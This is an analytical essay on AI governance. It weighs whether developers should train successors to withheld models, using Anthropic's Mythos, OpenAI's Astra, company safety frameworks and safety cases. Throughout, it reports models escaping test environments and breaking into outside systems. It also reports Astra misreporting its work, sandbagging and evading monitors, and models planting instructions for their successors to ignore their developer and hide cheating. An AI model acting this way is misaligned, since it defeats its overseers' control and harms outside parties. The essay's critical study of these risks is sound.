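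The quality of the findings is a more serious problem. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the November findings they reviewed, but Help Net Security cautions that the sample in May was unlikely to be random, so the unreviewed findings may be worse. In an early batch, reviewers upheld only one of the eight "Critical" ratings that Mythos gave. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were minor.

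Glasswing was still useful. Mozilla's repairs alone probably made a lot of people safer, and it seems sensible that Anthropic let defenders use Mythos Preview before the public. A reasonable objection is that a private company chose whose software to protect first. The April essay on Schneier's blog raised this objection and argued that medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks might get less help than the largest software companies. Anthropic partly met the objection in June by adding about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

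But all of this supports using the existing model. A successor that finds more flaws would mostly add to a queue that people can't clear. Anthropic admitted in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In a July survey of more than 80 US security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37 per cent said their biggest barrier to making their software supply chains safer was detecting more flaws than they could repair. Only 11 per cent said they would invest in more detection next. In the spring, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These repairs were among the fastest of the season, largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

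There are two good replies. First, a more capable model might be better at checking reports and writing patches, as well as at finding flaws. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. Second, attackers will eventually have models that can find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that one generation of models can miss a lot, though its engineers may also have looked harder the second time.

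Both replies depend on repair speeding up. If a developer has a lead of 6 to 12 months and a backlog that would take years to clear, many of the extra vulnerabilities its successor finds will still be unfixed when rivals can find them too. The defence argument would be a much better reason to build a successor if the developer had shown that the new model reduced the backlog. Anthropic's October programme for security professionals already promises access to "future models", so the company seems to be counting on successors whether or not they reduce the backlog.

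### A better-behaved model can replace the withheld one

The clearest example is OpenAI, which withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The argument for building a successor is strongest when a developer's staff already rely on a faulty model every day. A better-aligned successor could take over that work and lower the risk, whereas stopping would leave the faulty model in use.

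This requires the developer to retire the old model and not give the new one so much extra freedom that the gain disappears. The successor must also be better behaved. The newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results were mixed.

More alignment training can often improve an existing model's behaviour without making it more capable. If that works, there is no safety reason to increase its capability at the same time. The developer might answer that the fault is too deep in the base model for this training to fix. That is a real reason to train a new base model, though the new one needn't be more capable. The developer might also answer that customers won't switch to a model that is only more honest. That is a commercial reason, and the company should not present it as a safety reason.

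### Science, medicine and revenue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, delay means that people will die of diseases that an earlier successor would have helped to cure.

The harm from delay can be roughly compared with the danger. Say a successor would save 100,000 lives a year, so a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the delay also makes a catastrophe that would kill a billion people less likely, it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes when it lowers the chance by 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points. For someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent, that is only one two-hundredth of the risk. These numbers are invented, and a delay could increase the risk if a less careful rival took the lead.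 Even so, the successor's large benefits don't settle whether to delay it, because the possible losses are so much larger.

The benefits also don't depend on release. An unreleased version of Claude helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. A developer could similarly use its withheld model for disease research before building another. Candidate drugs still need trials in people, so a model that proposes more of them won't necessarily shorten the wait for treatments.

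The revenue argument is less inspiring but probably more influential. OpenAI set up its commercial arm in 2019, saying its mission would take billions of dollars. Research on frontier models needs expensive computers and people whom other companies also want to hire. A developer that sells nothing can't fund that research for long, and if a safety-minded company goes bankrupt, its competitors will continue the work without it.

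A withheld model can also earn money. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, after $100 million in free credits. The revenue that pays for safety research also pays for the next pretraining run. The argument that building a successor funds safety research would be more convincing with figures showing what share of new revenue goes to safety, and whether that share rises as the models become more dangerous.

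Money also gives executives a reason to believe the other arguments. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared their executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by the time Mills's report appeared, and its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The warning is honest, but the company now answers to shareholders who bought the stock hoping for growth.

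### The dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills's 24 November report on Axios suggests that many of the developers' own staff find these reasons unconvincing. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the newest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said that recent advances in reasoning had made these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Several employees at frontier companies said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

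Some insiders expected researchers to solve the problem of control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that its responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. A company can slow its releases and still train as fast as before, so OpenAI's reply doesn't address the people who want training stopped. Anthropic did address training and pointed to a delay in pretraining as evidence, but it would still decide for itself when to slow down.

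None of the sources is named, so outsiders can't check what they know or whether they have a grievance. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, and alarmed employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But the report fits what senior people have said under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

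The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, since someone can believe the problem is fixable and still want to stop until it is fixed. To support continuing, the optimists need to show that the solution will probably come from training more capable models, or that it will arrive before those models become dangerous. The pessimists need to explain why a halt at their own company would make the world safer if others carried on. Their answer depends on the competition argument and on whether each developer adds its own risk or only competes to be first.

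### Releasing the model, keeping it or stopping

Releasing a model with safeguards gives the public its benefits, brings in money and lets outsiders examine it. This approach requires good enough safeguards, and companies can quickly change their minds about whether they have them. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 a week later. Perhaps Anthropic had hoped for filters that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones that also blocked some harmless requests, which is a reasonable compromise when the danger is misuse.

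Keeping the model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but the dangers inside the company remain. According to Business Today, some insiders favour a variation in which the company offers limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer might receive a proof or a repaired program without being able to ask the model for anything else. This would preserve much of the scientific benefit and some of the revenue, but it would also leave a few companies with sole control over the most capable systems.

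Stopping training prevents the risk from growing with each new model, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the existing model, which staff may still use and thieves may still steal. A company that stops alone for a long time could also lose its lead. But if safety research can make progress on existing models, stopping gives that research time to catch up.

A company could release its present model with safeguards and also stop training the next one for six months, though the developers' reasons tend to obscure this option. Customers would still pay, scientists would still have a very capable model, and defenders would have time to work through their backlog. This wouldn't suit a model withheld over misalignment, which needs repair first. For a model withheld over misuse, most of the reasons for building a successor also support this combination, at least for a while, with competition the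 main exception.

Some AI safety writers think that keeping a dangerous, misaligned model internal is the worst option, worse even than releasing it. They expect models to keep improving and don't expect anyone to solve alignment soon, so they think some kind of disaster is inevitable. In their view, an early disaster would come from a weaker model and do less damage, and it might frighten the public and governments into acting. Better containment and later releases would only postpone the disaster until models are stronger. Meanwhile, the company would use its hidden model to speed up research, and might end up with a far more powerful system that is also misaligned.

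They also point out that companies have selfish reasons to keep models internal. Doing so reduces their legal liability, leaves more computing power for their own research, and prevents rivals from training on the model's output. These writers want more openness about what happens inside companies and less public pressure to delay releases, but they don't want companies to rush them or weaken their controls.

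An internal model can do great harm, but releasing it doesn't stop the developer from using it internally. Anthropic's staff could still use a released model to build its successor, and release would add the risk of public misuse while bringing in more revenue to fund that work. Release helps only if the public attention it draws changes what the company does.

A disaster is also far from certain to lead to good policy. Governments might take over the research and make it more secret, or they might do very little. The people hurt in the early disaster would have had no say in whether better policy was worth the harm. And if safety research is making any progress, postponing a disaster is valuable because the developer may be better prepared when the stronger model arrives.

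An unreleased model can also alarm the public. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was internal, and California still sued over the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House also summoned the leading AI executives a few months after models first escaped their test environments. But people heard about these models because the models had broken into somebody else's computers. If a model quietly distorted research on its successor, there would be no outside victim to complain, and the public would depend on the developer to notice and report the problem.

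## When do developers' own rules require them to stop training?

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic published rules for what they would do if a model became too dangerous. Writing the rules early should help, because it is harder to agree to stop once a model is nearly finished and a rival is about to launch its own. The rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop some activity, such as selling the model or training it. Which of these the company must stop matters for a model it is already withholding.

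### Rules about release and rules about development

A release rule forbids a company from offering a model to customers until adequate safeguards are in place, but the company can still train and use the model. A development rule forbids the company from making the model more capable until adequate safeguards are in place, even if it never plans to sell the model. A company with only release rules could withhold every model it built and keep training stronger ones without breaking its rules.

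METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. Nine companies had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and six, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment.

A company may have to restrict release long before it has to stop development, although these counts make the two kinds of rule look about equally important. OpenAI's lower threshold restricts release, and only its higher one stops development. Meta promised to stop development only at the highest of its three risk levels.

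There are sensible reasons to restrict a model's release rather than its development. Most of the dangers these policies cover involve someone using the model to make a weapon or attack computers, and keeping the model from that person prevents much of the harm. A release rule is also easier to follow, because the company can test one finished model before launch, whereas a development rule requires it to test the model repeatedly during training and be ready to stop partway through. Stopping training is probably also more disruptive, since it can delay every later model.

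### OpenAI's 2023 draft

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan to rate each model, first without safeguards and then with them, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The worst score with safeguards would determine what OpenAI could do next.

| Worst score with safeguards | Release | Further development |
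|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | Not allowed | Only work that improves safety |

By 2023, OpenAI had already decided that it could be right to keep training a model it would not release, as long as the danger was high but not critical. Anyone who finds this contradictory disagrees with the policy itself, which OpenAI did not invent in 2026 to excuse its actions.

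OpenAI also included a worked example that closely resembles Astra. In it, staff find a better way of prompting their models and forecast that a model still in training will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would reduce the risk to high. An outside auditor confirms that the safeguards are sufficient before any training takes the model to critical risk.

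### The 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels and the persuasion category. It still covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

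The strictest wording is in the list of thresholds. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Elsewhere, the document also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Together, these passages require OpenAI to write a standard and then meet it, but the halt lasts only until the standard is written.

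The 2025 version was stricter than the 2023 draft in some ways. It no longer exempted safety work from the halt, and it made the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach. The draft required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version required it to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model could also reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

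Other changes gave OpenAI more room for judgement. The company stopped rating models a second time with their safeguards on, and planned to assess each safeguard separately. It had good reason to, because a clever user may still get harmful help from a model that refused every request in a test. But outsiders can check a score against a limit more easily than whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the new version for leaving it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide, and called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high". Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the new version.

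OpenAI can also lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. A Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The 2023 draft had the same basic arrangement but contained a firmer promise of outside audits. In the 2025 version, outside testing depends on whether OpenAI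 thinks a model warrants it and whether good testers are available.

### Did OpenAI follow its rules on GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but allowed work that met them to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

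OpenAI's framework requires a halt for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet given Astra that rating. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add safeguards during development, but the halt requirement does not clearly apply. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after announcing its doubts. By then it had written stricter requirements for training. It had also restarted its largest RL run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before confirming the rating.

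OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that the requirement to halt never took effect, because the stricter standard was ready before the rating was final. But the rule has a weakness, since a company that controls when the rating becomes final can write the standard first and never have to stop. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it deserves credit for announcing its doubts within a day. Under the 2023 draft, though, a forecast alone would have required OpenAI to stop training until safeguards were in place.

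OpenAI did not make this argument itself. *Path to Astra* briefly describes what safeguards for a Critical model have to achieve, but it does not mention the order to halt. The 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. Outsiders therefore have to infer the Critical standard from blog posts and guess when OpenAI considered it finished.

The next condition required safeguards to reduce the risk enough during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of its actions and reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff could not show within the next 30 minutes that a top-severity alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the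 activity. The company estimated that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered.

These measures are substantial, but they did not always work. On 20 September, the alert arrived well within the target, but the automatic shutdown failed, so OpenAI could not carry out the good standard it had specified. If the halt ends as soon as the company has written a standard, a failure like this can happen after training has resumed.

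The last condition was that the risk of severe harm had to be low enough for release. The best evidence for this came from tests based on the Hugging Face attack. Models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

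The evidence about monitoring was weaker. The 2025 framework suggests that if a model with High or Critical abilities can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI should require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, but said Astra was still less likely than Sol to break its restrictions.

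That reply addresses Astra's tendencies, but the framework also covers its capabilities. The framework describes this only as a "potential response", so OpenAI may not have broken a rule. But a company that relies on monitors during training should be able to explain why those monitors would work against a model that can evade them.

OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework. It slowed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards and published more about them than it had to. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decided when it applied, and outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the rule ever required the company to stop training completely.

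### After August

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it rated Astra under the existing thresholds while still working on new ones. Axios reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As of 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements and does not replace the older document.

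OpenAI described its new approach most fully in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.

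This is a real improvement for internal use, because a model must pass a review before employees can rely on it for practical work. It limits training less, because training takes place in the research stage, before that review. For training, OpenAI relies more on the written safety arguments it began to develop in September. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also vague, since the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

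The reviews could help with a gap in the older framework, which sets its thresholds by what a model can do, not how it behaves. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its authorisation and reported its work badly. Those faults alone would not trigger a halt under the 2025 version, although they would count against the safeguards if the model also had dangerous abilities. The gap matters more if such faults are common, and Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

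### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a broader commitment to pause training more powerful models if the company's models improved faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. This commitment applied to training itself, whatever the company planned to release.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR examined, paired each threshold with required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR still counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development.

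In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic limited that commitment to times when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and gave the competition argument as its reason. It now puts more weight on publishing its risk assessments, such as the August report that disclosed Model 2.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already raised an objection that applies to this kind of rule. They warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all end up weakening their standards together, each truthfully citing the others as the reason.

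Such a rule might require little. Suppose two companies both promise to pause for safety if they are more than six months ahead. If one is four months ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. If one is seven months ahead, it has to pause, but it can start again after a month, when its lead is down to six months. The promise therefore doesn't make either company pause in a close race, when both are under the most pressure to hurry.

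Anthropic could reply that a promise it would break under pressure is worse than a weaker one it will keep. This reply has some merit, and changing the policy openly was better than ignoring it. But the old promise also pushed Anthropic to finish its safeguards on time, because it would have had to stop training if they were late. A company that is not clearly ahead no longer faces that pressure from its own rules.

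It is unclear whether the new rule has ever applied. Anthropic's June forecast of how long rivals would need to match Mythos implied a significant lead, but OpenAI's progress with Astra suggests the lead was smaller. Anthropic also did not consider its safeguards inadequate for using Mythos Preview internally, so it would have seen no need to pause even under the older policy.

In August, OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not. Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and pointed to its guardrails against misaligned behaviour, according to Axios. Less than three weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Those break-ins happened in misconfigured tests, so they don't prove that the guardrails fail in ordinary use, but they reflect badly on the company's controls during development.

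### How the companies compare

The table gives OpenAI's framework as it applied to Astra and Anthropic's as revised in February 2026. The other policies are the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | What triggers action | Must training stop? | Who decides | Can the company waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Yes, until OpenAI has specified safeguards at the Critical standard | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Partly: it can accept remaining risk, or adjust safeguards because of a rival |
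| Anthropic | Inadequate safeguards for a dangerous model | Only with a significant lead over competitors | Anthropic | Yes, if it judges that its lead is too small |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Under some conditions | Google DeepMind | Yes, by changing its policy |
| Meta | Critical risk in cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons | Yes, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta | Yes, by changing its policy |
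| xAI | Measured limits for malicious use and loss of control | No; xAI has conditions only for halting deployment | xAI | It has no rule on halting training to waive |

All of these companies can rewrite their policies, although California can fine a large developer for breaking the one it has published. Meta's rule is the clearest as written, but it depends on what Meta counts as mitigation. A company that wants to continue training can usually find some measure that reduces the risk, but it is difficult to judge whether the measure reduces it enough.

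Stelling and colleagues describe a better rule. A company would choose a measure of danger and a matching measure of control, and decide in advance how good the control must be at each level of danger. To use invented figures, if a model could complete half of a set of test attacks, the company's monitors might have to catch 99 in 100 attempts at misuse. If they caught only 95, the company would pause. Anyone who saw the results would know whether the company had to stop.

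The policies of 2025 fell far short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so solutions to much of the shortfall already existed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

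The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they wrote about pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can have such conditions and still leave itself free to continue.

Most companies also lacked anyone independent to challenge the decision. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

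Low scores are less damning for a young industry than for an established one such as aviation. The researchers also scored companies' written policies, which can differ from their practices. OpenAI paused in July and September 2026 after security incidents, though the capability thresholds in its framework did not specifically require it to. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first in the study, and OpenAI is rewriting its own, so the scores reflect the two companies' 2025 promises better than their current rules.

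## What would a safety case for further training have to show?

Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of developing a Critical model, but what counts as sufficient is open to argument. In other industries, the standard practice is for a company to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for training.

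### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for using safety cases in AI, explains why they spread. Energy, petrochemicals and transport had relied on design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires a company to argue directly that its system is safe, and the reviewer assumes it is unsafe until the company gives convincing reasons.

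For example, in a safety case for a jet engine, the top claim is that the engine is safe enough for passenger flights. One of many sub-claims is that it won't break apart if it sucks in a bird. The evidence comes from tests in which engineers fire birds into a running engine, and one assumption is that real birds will be no heavier than those in the tests. The manufacturer must also argue that the tests resemble real accidents closely enough. An airline that starts flying where birds are heavier than those tested can't rely on the old case.

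The developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. In aviation and nuclear power, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is and how bad it would be, set an acceptable level of risk, and update the case when something changes.

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI model in which unacceptable risk meant at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Showing that the risk is below this threshold by running the model and waiting would take about 30 million years, because after n years without a disaster, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 3 ÷ n. The developer therefore has to infer the risk from things it can test, and much of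 a reviewer's work is to check that inference.

The easiest argument in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. A developer can't make that argument for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as able to attack many well-defended systems. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards would hold, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for such models.

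They also acknowledged that critics say safety cases create false confidence, and that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. Most practitioners think it does work.

### What AI developers borrowed

Buhl and colleagues wrote mainly about using safety cases to decide whether to deploy a model, and mentioned deciding whether to begin a training run only as another possible use. Feakins and colleagues think this emphasis on deployment, which is common in AI, misses much of the point. In their view, AI researchers have taken the safety case's name and basic idea but left out much of the discipline.

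Their main complaint is that developers tend to write AI safety cases after development. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing unacceptable and argues that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. For AI, those earlier decisions would include whether to leave dangerous material out of pretraining and whether to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. A safety case that covered such decisions would have had to justify GPT-6 Astra's looped design before OpenAI trained the model.

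Feakins and colleagues also found an AI template that went directly from test results to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the results were enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

They also object to writing a separate case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This matters for a withheld model because a case that covered only the next RL run could treat the base model as given, even if the base model caused the problem.

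The charge is largely fair, but more discipline would solve only part of the problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, agree that AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management. They also say the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. Nobody can predict what a model will learn from a month of RL as reliably as engineers can predict how metal wears out. Feakins and colleagues could answer that safety cases often deal with uncertainty, and that a developer who can't predict the result of a training run should have to say so before starting it.

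### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, the day it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

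The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and AI agents look for flawed tasks and repair them, and engineers adjust the graders so that they don't reward cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set "blocking thresholds" for that rate. Automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning.

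Containment means keeping the model out of systems it has no permission to use. OpenAI wants several layers of protection, repeated tests for gaps in them, and tamper-proof records of the model's actions. Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, the run should pause automatically.

That last rule would not have helped on 20 September, when an employee promptly acknowledged the alert but the shutdown failed. A safety case therefore has to cover what happens after someone sees an alert.

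*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's detailed account in Chinese, explains that the guidelines also require someone who did not write the safety case to write a dissenting report. That person must look for weaknesses in the case and estimate the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research division or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it.

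According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, including as training data and as grades for other models. This may be the most useful recommendation for a developer with a withheld model. Suppose a developer learns in November that a model it used in August had been hiding mistakes. With good records, it could find and remove everything that came from that model. But if another model had already trained on this material, the developer might have to go back to a version of that second model saved before the training.

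thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good aspirational list but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted any attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is good news about the safeguards and bad news about the model, and a safety case depends on both.

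The guidelines apply only to RL, not to pretraining or deployment. The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described on 18 November partly fill this gap, because reviewers must decide whether the protections as a whole are enough for the model's abilities and what it can access.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. So for now, a case for further training has to hold even if the model turns out to be misaligned.

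### A case for retraining a withheld model

Suppose a developer withheld a model because it exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The developer now wants to start a new RL run on the same base model. The safety case sketched below uses invented limits, and a real one would be far longer.

The top claim might be that four weeks of RL on this base model, in this closed research environment, carries less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm to anyone outside the company. This claim does not cover use by employees or sale to customers, which would need their own safety cases. It assumes that nobody changes the research environment or the training plan during the run.

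| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault came from the earlier RL, not from the base model | Small repeats of the old run without the suspected tasks; tests on versions saved before and after RL | The fault appears even without those tasks |
| The new run will not teach the fault again | Review of tasks and graders; a record of where the withheld model's output went; regular tests for overstepping and false reports | Graders that reward false reports; the withheld model's output in the new data; worse behaviour in later versions |
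| A model that tries to reach outside systems will fail | Repeated attempts by the strongest models available; inspection by people who did not build the environment | Any unexplained contact with an outside system |
| Staff will notice a serious attempt and stop the run in time | Planted examples of misbehaviour; surprise shutdown drills | A failed shutdown; reasoning that monitors can no longer follow |
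| The model will not outgrow the safeguards during the run | Forecasts from smaller runs; tests of ability at fixed intervals | Ability above the range in which the developer tested the safeguards |

The developer still has to explain how the sub-claims support the top claim. If the first two are true, a serious attempt is unlikely, and if the third and fourth are also true, any attempt will probably fail. The fifth means that the evidence for the other four still applies as the model changes. Suppose the developer can show that there is at most a 1 in 20 chance of a serious attempt during the run, and at most a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The chance of harm is then at most 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit.

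If the fault turns out to be in the base model, a serious attempt is almost certain. The chance of harm then rises to about 1 in 100, ten times the limit, and the developer can't go ahead without much stronger safeguards. OpenAI has not said publicly where GPT-6.1 Astra's faults came from, so the first sub-claim would probably take the most work in its case.

OpenAI's record shows that some of these defeats are realistic. The September incident would have defeated both the third and fourth sub-claims. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that some OpenAI models inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. During training, an unreleased model also passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't show how often such behaviour happens. Still, they are a good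 reason to demand a full record of where a withheld model's output went.

Some of the outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November may produce evidence for cases like this. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research is assessing: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims would support the second and fourth rows of the table, but a developer that can't yet rely on alignment would also need to support the third.

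### Evidence from an earlier model

Most of the evidence for a new run comes from existing models, but the run is meant to produce a more capable one. Containment that held last month's model in testing may not hold next month's. Aircraft makers have a milder version of this problem when they modify a design, because a modified aircraft doesn't get better at finding weaknesses in its own safety systems, as a more capable model might.

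A developer can deal with some of this by setting limits beyond which the case no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allowed for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip a model, and for extra training that used up to 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining. Beyond either limit, the developer had to write a new case. If pretraining took 10²⁶ calculations, as in their example, a further run of 2 × 10²⁵ would exceed the limit even though the base model was the same.

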